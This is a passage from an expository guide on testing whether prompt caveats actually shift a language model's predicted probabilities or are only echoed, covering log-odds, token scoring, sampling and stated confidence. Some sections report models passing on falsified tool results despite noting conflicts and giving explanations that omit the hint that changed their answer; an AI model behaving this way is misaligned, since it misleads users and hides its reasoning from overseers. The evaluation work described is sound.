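# Does a prompt change what a language model predicts, or only what it says? How to measure the effect of caveats and instructions

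## Repeating a caveat and changing a prediction

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a prompt is. A chatbot builds its reply by drawing from those probabilities, one small piece of text at a time. People often put a caveat in the prompt, meaning a statement that should change how the model answers, such as a warning that a source is unreliable, a limit on which facts the model may use, or a note that its answers tend to be overconfident. Often the reply only echoes the caveat, which means that it restates or acknowledges the caveat but gives the same answer the model would have given without it.

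A model can write almost the same text whether it is only repeating a caveat or has changed its prediction. To tell which happened, we need to measure its probabilities with and without the caveat, and describing that measurement requires some terms.

### Tokens, odds and scores

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. Researchers usually work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of a probability, because it turns that product into a sum.

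A temperature setting controls how the software draws from the distribution. The model computes a raw score for each token, the software divides the score by the temperature T, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T). At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values concentrate the draws on the most likely token, and higher values spread them out. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

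Developers first train a base model only to predict text. Most then train it further to follow instructions, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products. Many instruction-tuned models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer.

For a yes-or-no question, it often helps to convert the probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has about 2.2, and 0.1 has about −2.2. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so one number can describe how much a sentence in a prompt changed the prediction, whatever the starting probability.

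Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and asked whether it implies that the man is outdoors. The model put 99.8% on "neutral" and 0.2% on "entailment". After they inserted the word "greyish" before "building", which should not affect the answer, it put 6.1% on "neutral" and 93.8% on "entailment". The two probabilities changed by 93.7 and 93.6 percentage points, so the total variation distance is 0.94.

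The distance has no sign, so it doesn't show the direction of a change, which matters for a caveat. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) measure direction in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*. They hold the input fixed and subtract the rate at which a model picks a label under a neutral prompt from the rate under the prompt being tested.

Two further measures compare forecasts with what happened. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that, for example, events given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Neither measure shows on its own whether a caveat had any effect.

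### A source that is right 60% of the time

Suppose 30% of a shop's shipments arrive late, and a tracking service reports that a particular shipment is late. One prompt adds that the service is right 90% of the time. A second prompt instead includes the caveat that the service is right only 60% of the time, and is otherwise identical. Each figure holds whether or not the shipment is late. How probable is it that this shipment is late?

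Bayes' rule gives the answer as the share of "late" reports that are true. For the 90% service,

P(late | report) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

For the 60% service, the same calculation gives 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39. On the log-odds scale, a report from a source with accuracy r adds ln(r/(1−r)) to the starting value of ln(0.30/0.70).

| Accuracy of the source | Log-odds the report adds | Resulting log-odds | Probability of "late" |
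|---|---|---|---|
| No report | none | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| 60% | +0.41 | −0.44 | 0.39 |
| 90% | +2.20 | +1.35 | 0.79 |

The warranted shift is how much the answer should change if the model takes the caveat into account. The tester sets it before running the test. Here the answer should fall from 0.79 to 0.39, a shift of 1.79 on the log-odds scale. A model that disregarded the report entirely would fall to 0.30, which is too far because a weak source is still some evidence.

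An echoing model writes that the service is not very reliable and that the report calls for caution, but its probability stays near 0.79. If the service is right 60% of the time, the correct probability is 0.39. Answering 0.79 then has an expected Brier score of about 0.40 (lower is better), compared with 0.24 for answering 0.39 and 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on real models. Two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, were given four-option exam questions and told which option an independent predictor had picked. The prompt said that the predictor is correct with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options. Such a predictor picks the correct option with probability r and any given wrong one with probability (1−r)/3, so the named option's log-odds should move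 by ln(3r/(1−r)). At r = 25% the shift should be zero, because the pick carries no information, but the observed shifts were +2.7 in Qwen and +1.6 in Gemma. The named option's average probability rose from about 49% to 85% in one model and to 72% in the other.

The stated number did have some effect. As accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the warranted shift grows by 5.89. Qwen's shift grew by 1.46, about a quarter of that, and Gemma's by 0.40, about a fifteenth. These models have only a few billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

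Models may differ in how they respond to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributes wrong answers to a source described as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. Its Gemma model adopted the wrong answer in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases, respectively, while its Qwen model stayed between 26% and 28%. GPT-5.4 also varied little, staying between 7% and 10%. Qwen's nearly constant rate suggests that it disregards the stated reliability. This is less clear for GPT-5.4, because under Guo and colleagues' formula, a 90% reliable source should raise the probability of a wrong option that starts at 0.01 to only about 0.21, which would rarely change the answer. The adoption rates show how much a model responds to the stated reliability, but we would need the starting probabilities to tell whether it responds as much as it should.

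### Why "the distribution changed" settles nothing

Checking whether a caveat changed the model's distribution is a poor test for echoing. The caveat nearly always changes it, because repeating the caveat is itself a change in the next-token distribution. For example, a reply that opens "Given that the tracking service is often wrong" is very unlikely after a prompt that calls the service excellent, and quite likely after one that calls it poor.

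Suppose a tester draws 100 replies without the caveat and 100 with it. Without the caveat, 79 replies are "Yes, it was late" and 21 are "No". With the caveat, 79 are "The service is unreliable, but yes" and 21 are "The service is unreliable, so no". The two sets have no reply in common, so the total variation distance between the distributions of replies is 1, the largest possible. The distance between the distributions of answers is 0, because each set has 79 yes answers and 21 no answers.

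*Sample What You Say* (2026) has the formal version of this distinction. If the model produces reply y with probability P(y), and a parser φ reads an outcome off each reply, then the probability of outcome x is

π(x) = Σ P(y), summed over every reply y with φ(y) = x.

When a model only repeats a caveat, probability shifts among replies that parse to the same outcome. The probabilities of individual replies, P(y), change, but the probability of each outcome, π(x), stays the same. A test must therefore compare the answer distribution, meaning the probabilities of the possible answers to a fixed question, with and without the caveat. These probabilities can be read from token probabilities or estimated by repeated sampling. The caveat must also be relevant to the question. "How reliable is the service?" is unsuitable because a model can answer it by copying from the prompt.

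### What "underlying distribution" can refer to

People who ask whether a caveat "really" changed a model tend to have some underlying distribution in mind, and they could mean any of at least five.

- Token probabilities: the probability of "Yes" against "No" as the next token after a fixed question.
- Answer frequencies: how often each answer turns up when the tester samples many replies. Guo and colleagues drew as many as 500 per question and condition, because their models reasoned before answering.
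- Stated probabilities: the number that a model writes when someone asks for one. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares this kind of confidence with token probabilities, and finds that which of them looks better can depend on how one measures, even for the same answers.
- Choices: whether the model accepts a bet or orders a medical test. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use choices to check stated probabilities. If a model's choices still carry information about the outcome once its stated probability is fixed, then in their phrase it must "know more than they say".
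- Internal representations: the numerical activations inside the network. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, fitted simple classifiers to the activations of three models and could tell almost perfectly whether a tool had just returned a correct or a falsified result. The same models often passed the false result on.

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) call the step from a reading like these to a claim about cognition a linking hypothesis, and warn that a good fit under one linking hypothesis can vanish under another. Different readings can also give different results. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B how often a coin lands heads, and its probability for the next toss barely changed with the stated rate (a slope of 0.01, where 1 would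 be full agreement), although statements of this kind moved the estimates that small models report. A claim such as "the model now believes 0.39" is therefore incomplete without the reading that produced the number.

A stated probability is a better guide to a model's other outputs when the model is strong. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models for 16 kinds of output on the same cases, including probabilities, bets and decisions about screening patients for kidney disease. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case could predict outputs they had held back. For the most capable models it could, and one stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. For weak models the stated probability was a much poorer guide. Asking for a number is therefore a reasonable shortcut with a strong model, but this doesn't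 show that the number responds properly to a caveat. A model that ignores the caveat can still give outputs that are all consistent with a probability of 0.79.

### Mentioned or not, moved or not

A reply may or may not mention the caveat, and the answers may or may not change, so there are four cases. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same four cases for words inserted into a question. In its example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model attributes this to helpfulness. If "secretly" is inserted, the model may change its answer to "to take credit". Its explanation may then cite the new word, or it may still describe a generous colleague.

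When the answers change and the reply cites the caveat as the reason, the stated reason matches the behaviour. Siegel and colleagues give an example from the same model. They asked it whether a teacher warning her students is trying to have them enjoy a field trip, and it gave "neutral" a probability of 100%. When they added "exultantly" before "enjoy", it gave "contradiction" a probability of 97.2%, and its explanation mentioned the added word.

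A model can also change its answer without mentioning what changed it, so a caveat's absence from the reply is poor evidence that it had no effect. In the "greyish" case, the explanation never mentioned the word that had reversed the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often this happens by planting hints in exam questions for 12 reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

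A model can also echo a caveat, repeating it without changing its prediction. Yang and colleagues falsified the results that AI agents received from tools such as a web search or a code executor. In runs where two Qwen reasoning models finally reported the false output of a calculation, their reasoning had noted a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, and had contained the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. A model can therefore express doubt about a result and still report it. The percentages don't measure how often a model notices a problem but fails to fix it, because they cover only runs that ended with the false output.

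The doubt in those runs came from the models' own reasoning. Yang and colleagues also tested something closer to a caveat. They attached a reliability score to falsified search results and instructed six models to take the score into account. The models adopted the false content 71.5% of the time when the score was 0.10 and 73.7% of the time when it was 0.95. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models treat dubious sources, reports similar behaviour in an earlier generation of models, including some that copied bad information out of their own reasoning "even as they warn against it".

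In the remaining case, the reply doesn't mention the caveat and the prediction doesn't change. This is correct if the caveat is about the tracking service and the question is about the shop's opening hours. If the question is whether the shipment was late, the model has failed to account for the caveat, but at least the reply doesn't suggest otherwise.

Siegel and colleagues point out that a model can repeat its whole input word for word and get a perfect score on any test that checks only whether the explanation includes the words that mattered. They instead correlate mention with influence across many examples, so a model gains nothing by mentioning everything. Cheah and colleagues count a word as influential only if the model's decision flips, which is workable for training but too coarse for caveats. A model that went from 0.79 to 0.55 would still answer "yes", so this measure would group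 it with models that only repeat the caveat, even though it had covered more than half of the distance.

### Which caveats have a computable answer

A change in the prediction isn't enough either, since a model can change it too much or in the wrong direction. To judge the change, we need to know how the prediction should change, and caveats differ a good deal in whether they give enough information to determine this.

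If a caveat states how reliable a report is, a tester can calculate how much the report should change the prediction. The prompt need not contain a prior, because the tester can start from the model's own answers without the report, as Guo and colleagues did. Similarly, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) elicits probabilities from the model, applies Bayes' rule to them, and compares the result with the probability the model gives after seeing the evidence. It makes no claim about what goes on inside the model. The caveat does have to specify how accurate the service is on late shipments and on punctual ones. A service that is right about 60% of all shipments might flag every late shipment and many punctual ones, in which case a "late" report warrants a probability of 0.43. It might also miss every late shipment and flag a few punctual ones, in which case a "late" report is always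 false. The 0.39 holds only because the service is equally accurate on late and punctual shipments.

Target frequencies are simpler still, because the prompt contains the correct distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked a model to choose between answers in given proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and called it 200 times for each target. On five different targets, it gave a single answer in at least 98% of calls. Always answering A puts the model at a total variation distance of 0.30 from a 70/30 target. When they swapped the proportions, the model switched from A to B. The instruction therefore had an effect, and the model would have passed a test that checked only whether the output changed. Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. A 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85 between the log-probabilities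 of the two answers, and some of the gaps were above 14. Reducing those to 0.85 would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

A model that follows the instruction "Ignore the tracking report" should give the answer it would give if the report were absent. The instruction contains no number to compare that answer with, so the tester has to run a reference condition, here the same prompt with the report removed. Guo and colleagues tested a similar instruction by placing a hint inside a mock web excerpt and warning that the excerpt was untrusted, with the words "Do not rely on its suggested answer". The warranted shift, relative to a prompt with no hint, is zero. In Qwen, a hint from a professor raised the log-odds of the suggested option by 3.67 without the warning and by 1.71 with it. For a hint from the user's dog, the figures were 2.01 and 0.99. The warning removed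 about half of the hint's effect, which is neither echoing nor compliance, and recording only whether the prediction moved would have hidden this.

"You may be overconfident" gives the model at most a direction in which to change its forecast, not an amount, and if its forecasts were already calibrated, it should leave them unchanged. Even the direction can be unclear. At 0.79, a less confident forecast is a lower one. At 0.39, it might be a higher one, closer to 0.5, where the model is least committed, or a lower one, closer to 0.30, the rate for shipments in general. A tester who wants to score the response has to choose between these beforehand, and even then the score can only show whether the forecast moved in the right direction.

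## Reading out a model's probabilities

After determining the warranted shift, a tester has to get an answer distribution from the model. The tester can look up the token probabilities of a fixed set of answers, draw many replies and count them, or ask the model to write down a probability. These methods differ in error and in how much computation they take, and they often give different results for the same model, so a caveat can seem to work when measured one way and have no effect when measured another.

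### Scoring a fixed set of answers

To score answers, the tester writes a question with a short list of possible answers, runs the model once on the prompt, and looks up each answer's probability as the next token. These probabilities rarely add up to 1, because the reply might also open with "Based" or "It", so the tester renormalises by dividing each one by their total. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 and "No" 0.15 for the late shipment, the renormalised probability of "Yes" is 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79.

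One run gives the whole distribution with no sampling error, so even a small shift is visible. The absolute probabilities are less trustworthy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) scored the options A to D of exam questions this way in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. It measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are sorted into bins by confidence. Instruction tuning raised this error by 0.13 on average, and the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, added another 0.03.

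Renormalising can also hide how rarely the model starts its reply with "Yes" or "No", and caveats make those openings rarer. Suppose that with the caveat the model puts 0.08 on "Yes", 0.02 on "No" and 0.90 on openings such as "Given that the service". The renormalised probability of "Yes" is 0.80. If it was also 0.80 without the caveat, the caveat seems to have done nothing, but the figure covers only a tenth of the replies, and the rest could favour either answer. The tester should therefore report the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" before renormalising, which here is 0.10. Starting the reply with "Answer:" for the model gets rid of the other openings, but the score then describes a reply that the model might never have started that way.

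The same answer can be worded in many ways, which is another source of error. "Yes", "yes", "It was late" and "Delayed" all mean the same thing here, so the tester has to add up their probabilities. A word with a space before it is also usually a different token from the word without one. When an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs, so longer answers tend to score lower. Some researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. This corrects for length, but the results are no longer probabilities and need not sum to 1.

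Using letters as answers avoids the wording problem, but a model can give a letter a higher probability regardless of the answer it labels. Suppose the log-odds of A are b + s, where b is the bias toward the letter and s is the contribution of the answer it labels. After the tester swaps the two answers, the log-odds of A are b − s, so half the difference between the two values is s. If the log-odds are 2.15 before the swap and −0.55 after it, s is 1.35, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79, and b is 0.80. If b is the same with and without the caveat, it also cancels when the tester subtracts the log-odds without the caveat from those with it, but it doesn't cancel when the tester subtracts probabilities.

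### Counting sampled replies

Sampling needs no access to token probabilities. The tester sends the same prompt n times, reads an answer off each reply and counts. If the true share of "yes" is p, the standard error of the count is

√(p(1−p)/n).

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 with 10 replies and 0.035 with 200. Halving it takes four times as many replies. For the tracking service, the warranted fall from 0.79 to 0.39 is about nine standard errors of the difference with 200 replies per prompt, but only two with 10. Even with 200, a fall from 0.79 to 0.74 would be hard to distinguish from no change, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.04.

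Counting replies gives the least precise estimates of log-odds when the probability is near 0 or 1. With n replies, the standard error is roughly 1/√(np(1−p)), which for 200 replies is 0.14 at p = 0.5 and 0.71 at p = 0.99. If all 200 replies agree, the tester learns only that the other answer probably has a probability below 1.5%. A caveat could cut the log-odds from 14 to 7, and all 200 replies would most likely still be identical both with and without it.

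It's also unclear whether the share of "yes" answers measures how likely the model thinks "yes" is. Someone who thinks a shipment is late with probability 0.79, and has to answer yes or no, should answer yes every time. A model that gives its best guess in this way would go from 200 "yes" answers to 200 "no" answers when the correct probability falls from 0.79 to 0.39, so its unanimity doesn't show how sure it is. Token probabilities have the same ambiguity, because counting answers sampled at temperature 1 is a way of estimating those probabilities.

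Temperature also affects the counts. At 0.6, a setting that some developers recommend for their reasoning models, a next-token probability of 0.79 for "Yes" against "No" becomes a share of about 0.90 in the sampled replies. If a caveat makes the model refuse or hedge more often, and the tester discards replies with no clear answer, the counts with and without the caveat no longer cover comparable sets of replies.

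Agreement among samples can also be used as a measure of confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on three reasoning models and 17 tasks. Agreement and stated confidence both became better measures with more samples, but agreement started out worse.

### When reasoning comes before the answer

A chain of thought changes what a token score measures. If r is a chain of thought, the probability of an answer is

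P(answer) = Σ P(r) × P(answer | r), summed over all possible chains.

A score taken after one chain gives only one of the terms P(answer | r), and that term mostly reflects the conclusion at the end of that chain. After "so the shipment was probably late", the model may put 0.99 on "Yes" even if half of its other chains would have ended in "No". The tester has to sample many chains and either count the answers or average the token scores across chains. Averaging gives a smaller error for the same number of chains, though the gain is slight if the scores are all near 0 or 1.

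Switching the reasoning off gives a single clean score. But if people use the model with reasoning on, that score measures the model under different conditions, and a caveat might have most of its effect during the reasoning.

### Asking for a number

Asking for a probability takes one call and works with any model. The wording matters because a caveat test needs the probability of a fixed event, whereas researchers usually ask how confident the model is in its own answer. For example, if a model responds perfectly to the tracking caveat, its probability of "late" falls from 0.79 to 0.39. But its answer also flips from "yes" to "no", so its confidence in its answer falls only from 0.79 to 0.61, less than half as much.

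There is no formula for the error of a stated number. Repeating the question shows how much the number varies, but not whether it is biased or too coarse to reflect a change. Models tend to use few values, mostly high ones, so the number can stay at 95 even when a caveat changes the model's prediction. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time if the prompt simply asks for a percentage.

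Token probabilities, where available, also help here. Suppose a model about to write a percentage puts 0.6 on "80", 0.3 on "70" and 0.1 on "40". The weighted average is 73, and it can fall even if 80 remains the most likely number. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that this kind of weighting made stated confidence more useful for deciding which answers to discard, at no extra cost.

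Copying is the failure that matters most for caveats. If the prompt gives the service's accuracy as 60% and the model replies that the shipment is late with probability 60%, the number has moved in the right direction, but it is the caveat's figure and not the correct answer, which is 39%. The tester should choose figures so that the correct answer doesn't appear in the prompt.

### Access to token probabilities in late 2026

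Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has released, can read the probability of every token. For closed models, access depends on the company. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main programming interface, still lists log-probabilities as an optional output but doesn't list the models that return them. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that support for such options varies, particularly among newer reasoning models.

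A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says log-probabilities have been unavailable for reasoning models since o1-preview. Another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, from January 2026, reports getting them from those two models with reasoning switched off, but getting an empty list when the request also imposed a fixed output format. In March, a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that a request for the top 20 tokens worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini.

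If token scores are still available only with reasoning switched off, this method won't work on OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run without reasoning, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can. It would be sensible to send a trial request before designing a test around token scores. For Astra, a tester should plan to sample answers and ask the model to state its probabilities.

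### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

The readings can differ completely. When Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 split between A and B, it gave only A, the more likely answer. It also answered A every time with no instruction about proportions, so the instruction's effect was visible only when they reversed the target and the model answered B.

A's log-probability exceeded B's by 6.5 without the instruction and by 14.75 with it. Asking for 30% B therefore made B nearly 4,000 times less likely relative to A. The model seems to have treated the request as a hint about the right answer.

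Jang, Kim and Lee then tried ten prompts on five target distributions, including a fair coin and an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5. The table gives the average total variation distance between the target and the output.

| Prompt | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's own measured frequencies | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear instructions, target restated | 0.48 |
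| The same facts told about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Naming the bias and asking the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Twenty example draws | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| A written-out sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| One reply listing 20 draws | 0.03 |
| One reply giving the probabilities | 0.03 |

Naming the bias is the closest of these to a caveat. It changed the output but did not improve it on average. The distance fell from 0.30 to 0.13 on the 70/30 target and rose from 0.60 to 0.78 on a target with two peaks.

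The sampling algorithm had the model think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.70. It failed because GPT-4o's numbers for this target all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the rule always called for A.

Jang, Kim and Lee conclude that the model knows the distribution but can't act on it. I think "knows" is too strong for these five targets, because the prompt contained the target. A model that reads "70% A, 30% B", restates it, and then answers A every time has shown only that it can copy the proportions. The remaining distance of 0.03 is also consistent with copying. The researchers scored the stated probabilities by drawing 200 random values from them with ordinary software, and even an exact copy of the targets would have an average distance of about 0.04 by chance.

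The lists of 20 draws aren't evidence of sampling either. Their order was almost the same from one reply to the next, so the model was composing a list with the right proportions. When the researchers asked for a list of one draw, the failure came back.

Survey questions are a better test of knowledge, since nothing in the prompt gives the answer. The researchers took 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, each with a five-point scale, and compared GPT-4o's output with how Americans had answered. They either asked the model to answer as each of 100 described people and pooled the results, or asked it once for the distribution of answers in the population. The pooled results differed from the real distribution by 0.46, and the distribution the model gave directly differed by 0.22. Using the demographic profiles of actual respondents didn't improve the pooled results (0.48). Even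 on the 25 questions where the direct answer was least accurate, its error was smaller than that of pooling (0.34 compared with 0.49).

So the model contains information about public opinion that its individual answers don't show. But the two procedures call for different kinds of answer. If a model correctly gives the most likely answer for each person, the resulting population will have too little variety, however much information the model contains. In repeated trials, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the combinations of person and question, as we would expect if it were giving its best guess.

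Instruction tuning appears to cause much of the collapse. On a plain request, the average distance rose between the base and instruction-tuned models from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Only the base models had worked examples in their prompts, three each, which could have biased the comparison. To rule this out, the researchers gave Qwen and its tuned version the same prompt and varied the strength of the tuning by interpolating between their weights. The distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.46.

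OLMo-2's developers released a version from every stage of training, and the distance increased at each stage. It was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example replies, 0.41 after training on preferences between replies, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Additional training does not by itself explain the increase, because a Qwen model with extra training on code and no instruction tuning had a slightly smaller distance than its base (0.17 against 0.20).

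Five other instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases. GPT-5.4 came closest, missing by 0.29 on average. A caveat test that counts a tuned model's answers can therefore miss a real change in its probabilities, and one that uses the model's stated distribution can show a change that comes only from copying.

### String Seed of Thought

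Models can sample properly if the prompt gives them a way to produce randomness. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string first and then use it to choose an answer. Models often do this by adding up the string's character codes and taking the remainder after dividing by some number. For a 70/30 split between A and B, the model could divide by 10 and answer A if the remainder is from 0 to 6.

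This works even when the characters are far from random, because summing their codes reduces the bias. Suppose each character has an even code with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The sum of n codes is then even with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4ⁿ, which for ten characters differs from one half by about 0.00005. Misaki and Akiba prove a general bound of this kind. They also prove a version for characters that depend on each other, as a model's do, using a more complex way of turning the string into a choice.

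They tested five models on five targets, with 100 replies at a time, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another distance that is zero for identical distributions. With a plain prompt for a coin that lands tails 70% of the time, GPT-4o scored 0.117 in every run, the exact value for answering "tails" 100 times out of 100. With the string, its score fell to 0.010. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 0.070 to 0.0015, compared with 0.0019 for a real random number generator. The method improved 24 of the 25 combinations of model and target. It is less reliable in models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, which can get the arithmetic wrong. If a model uses only the first character of its string, any bias in that character also carries over to its answers.

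Using this to repair the counting method wouldn't give the tester a new measurement. The model first takes a distribution from the prompt or works one out, and then draws from it. The counts therefore follow the number the model would have stated, and recovering that number this way takes 200 calls.

### Scores that depend on how one takes them

Token scores and stated numbers both depend on details that have little to do with the question. To isolate this effect, Kim and Kang, in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, hold the model's answer, its stated confidence and the correctness of the answer fixed, and change only the text before the answer when they read the token score. They tested 20 settings, combining five models with four sets of questions.

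The same answers had an average token score of 0.15 when preceded by only the question and "Answer:", and 0.73 when preceded by the prompt that had originally produced them. The gap in calibration error between stated and token confidence was 0.30 in the bare version, and changing the context shifted that gap by 0.29. In 8 of the 20 settings, the change reversed which of the two looked better calibrated.

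The ranking of answers changed too. Kim and Kang measured how often a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. With the bare version, stated confidence scored 0.13 higher. When they added an instruction to reply with only a short guess, and with no mention of confidence, it scored 0.02 lower, and with the full original prompt it scored 0.06 lower. Most of the effect came from the instruction, and very little from where the answer began.

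If the prompts with and without a caveat also differ in something else, such as the requested format, that difference could easily have a larger effect than the caveat. Even identical prompts don't always produce identical token scores. Qwen3.5-9B's scores changed with the padding that software adds when it processes several prompts together, so Kim and Kang scored its answers one at a time.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is spelled and whose answer it is. On a set of trivia questions, changing a correct answer from one accepted spelling to the standard one raised stated confidence by 0.11. Across all four sets, a correct answer got only 0.06 more than another model's wrong answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the user's message to the model's own turn, the stated percentage rose by 18 points on average.

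Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, ran a similar check on 10 methods of estimating confidence, using 11 models. They tested whether an estimate stays the same when the prompt is reworded, stays the same for answers with the same meaning, and changes for answers with different meanings. Most methods did well on the first two tests and poorly on the third. Their simulation shows why ordinary scores miss this weakness. An estimator that used only the question's difficulty and ignored the answer still had a calibration error of 0.01 and ranked right answers above wrong ones 83% of the time.

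A reading may stay the same under rewording only because it never changes at all, so stability alone is not enough to recommend it. Before concluding that a caveat had no effect, a tester should check that the reading changes when it should, for example when the tracking report is deleted.

### Choosing readings for a test

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of stated and token-based confidence. They asked 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, and compared the ratings with renormalised token probabilities. Averages for whole tasks and models correlated at 0.48, but across individual questions the average correlation was only 0.135. This correlation is low partly because both measures cluster near their maximum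 in tuned models, which leaves little variation to correlate. It is therefore weaker evidence that the two measures reflect separate quantities than it seems.

Their experiments with added text are more relevant to caveats. Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks at the start of the prompt all raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the token probabilities. Telling the model to report the probabilities in its final layer made no significant difference. Asking for a confidence rating barely changed the token probabilities, so a tester can usually measure both with the same prompt.

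*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports a correlation of 0.086 between stated confidence and readings from behaviour and activations, though the behavioural and activation readings agreed moderately with each other. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also reports that activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token-based confidence, and that the two parts overlapped little. Stated and token-based confidence each seem to capture real information that the other misses.

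Stated confidence and log-probabilities may measure different things. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated log-probabilities were more closely tied to correctness.

The best measure depends on what the tester wants to know. Token scores on the log-odds scale are best for finding out whether a caveat has any effect on direct answers, because they register changes too small to alter even one reply. To find out what users will see, the tester should sample at the users' own settings, with reasoning on if they have it on. For comparison with a computed value such as 0.39, the tester should ask the model to state a probability, because the shares of sampled answers may reflect best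 guesses rather than estimates of that value. If the caveat is meant to make a model hold back when it's unsure, stated confidence is a reasonable first measure, which the tester should check against the model's actual abstentions.

I would take at least two readings in every case, chosen to fail in different ways. Suppose the stated probability falls from 0.79 to 0.39, but the model still chooses to reorder the goods exactly as often as before. A tester who looked only at the stated probability would conclude that the caveat had worked, although it hadn't changed the decision that depends on that probability. In the earlier example where the log-odds fell from 14 to 7, token scores would show that the caveat affected the prediction, and sampling would show that no user would notice. Two wordings of the same request for a percentage don't count as two readings, since the model can copy the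 caveat's figure into both. The tester should also decide beforehand which reading settles the question, because when there are several, one will often show the hoped-for shift.

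## Setting up the prompts: a warning with and without the material it warns about

The simplest way to test a caveat is to compare a prompt that contains it with one that doesn't. This comparison can mislead, even with perfect measurements of the model's probabilities, because a caveat can change an answer without changing how the model treats the material it warns about. A warning may just make the model less likely to answer "yes", or more likely to choose whichever answer looks safest.

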